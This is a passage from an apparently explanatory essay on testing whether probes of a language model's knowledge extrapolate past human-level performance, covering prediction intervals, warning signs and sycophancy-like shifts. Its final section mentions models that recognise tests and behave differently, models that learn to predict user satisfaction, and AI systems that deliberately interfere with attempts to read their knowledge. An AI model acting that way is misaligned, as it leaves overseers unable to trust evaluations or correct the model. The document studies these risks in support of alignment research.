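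The published interval has to allow for chance. With 400 questions, sampling error alone gives a range of about 11% to 19%, and uncertainty about the curve widens it, perhaps to 9–23%. A measured error of 30% would count against the trend. Almost any result would fall within an interval of 2–60%, so a successful prediction would show very little. The researchers should also fix the questions, the layer and the way of training the probe beforehand. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting these until the larger model's error fit the curve.

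OpenAI partly ran this kind of test with its held-out GPT-4 model, but on questions people can answer. Kordi and colleagues expect their pattern of weak generalization to hold at other model sizes, and someone could turn that into a numerical prediction for a model with 70 billion parameters or more.

A successful prediction doesn't help much if every model in the series is below human level, because a steady curve and one that bends later can look the same up to that point. Researchers would therefore do best to combine the two tests, using questions that experts got wrong and a series in which the smaller models are worse than experts at the task and the larger ones are better. A correct prediction across that boundary would be the best evidence for extrapolation, especially if it held in fields as different as mathematics and chess.

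### Results that should lower confidence

Some results would count against extrapolation even if average accuracy kept improving:

- **Accuracy falls with difficulty at a fixed model size.** This is most worrying on questions that the model can solve by itself, because the knowledge is there and the probe or student has missed it.
- **Larger models share more human mistakes.** Suppose experts get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. A probe on a small model makes 200 mistakes, 40 of them the same as the experts', and a probe on a large model makes 120, of which 70 are the same. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 88%, but the probe has moved closer to human opinion where it matters.
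- **Stated opinions change the verdict.** Canavan and colleagues had models choose between two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing a solution's grammatical tense cost most methods less than 2 points.
- **A classifier that sees only the wording does as well as the probe.** The probe's success would then be no evidence about what the model represents.
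- **Larger models repeatedly fall outside the published intervals.** One miss could be bad luck or a badly trained model. Several in the same direction would mean that the trend has changed.

### Values, intentions and models that recognise a test

A probe could pass both tests and still fail on the questions that matter for alignment. A proof can settle whether a conjecture is true, but there is no comparable way to establish whether a million-line program does what its user wanted. The user might find out by running it, but some faults take years to appear, and a model could learn to predict the user's satisfaction, which is again a human judgement. Values are harder still, because people may disagree about them even when they know all the facts. Models are also rewarded for getting mathematics right, so the truth of a conjecture may be unusually easy to read from their activations.

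A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and a list of famous conjectures to mark true or false looks very much like a test. Researchers could put the statements in ordinary research work, but a capable model might still notice. Canavan and colleagues' experiments do not cover AI systems that deliberately interfere with attempts to read their knowledge.
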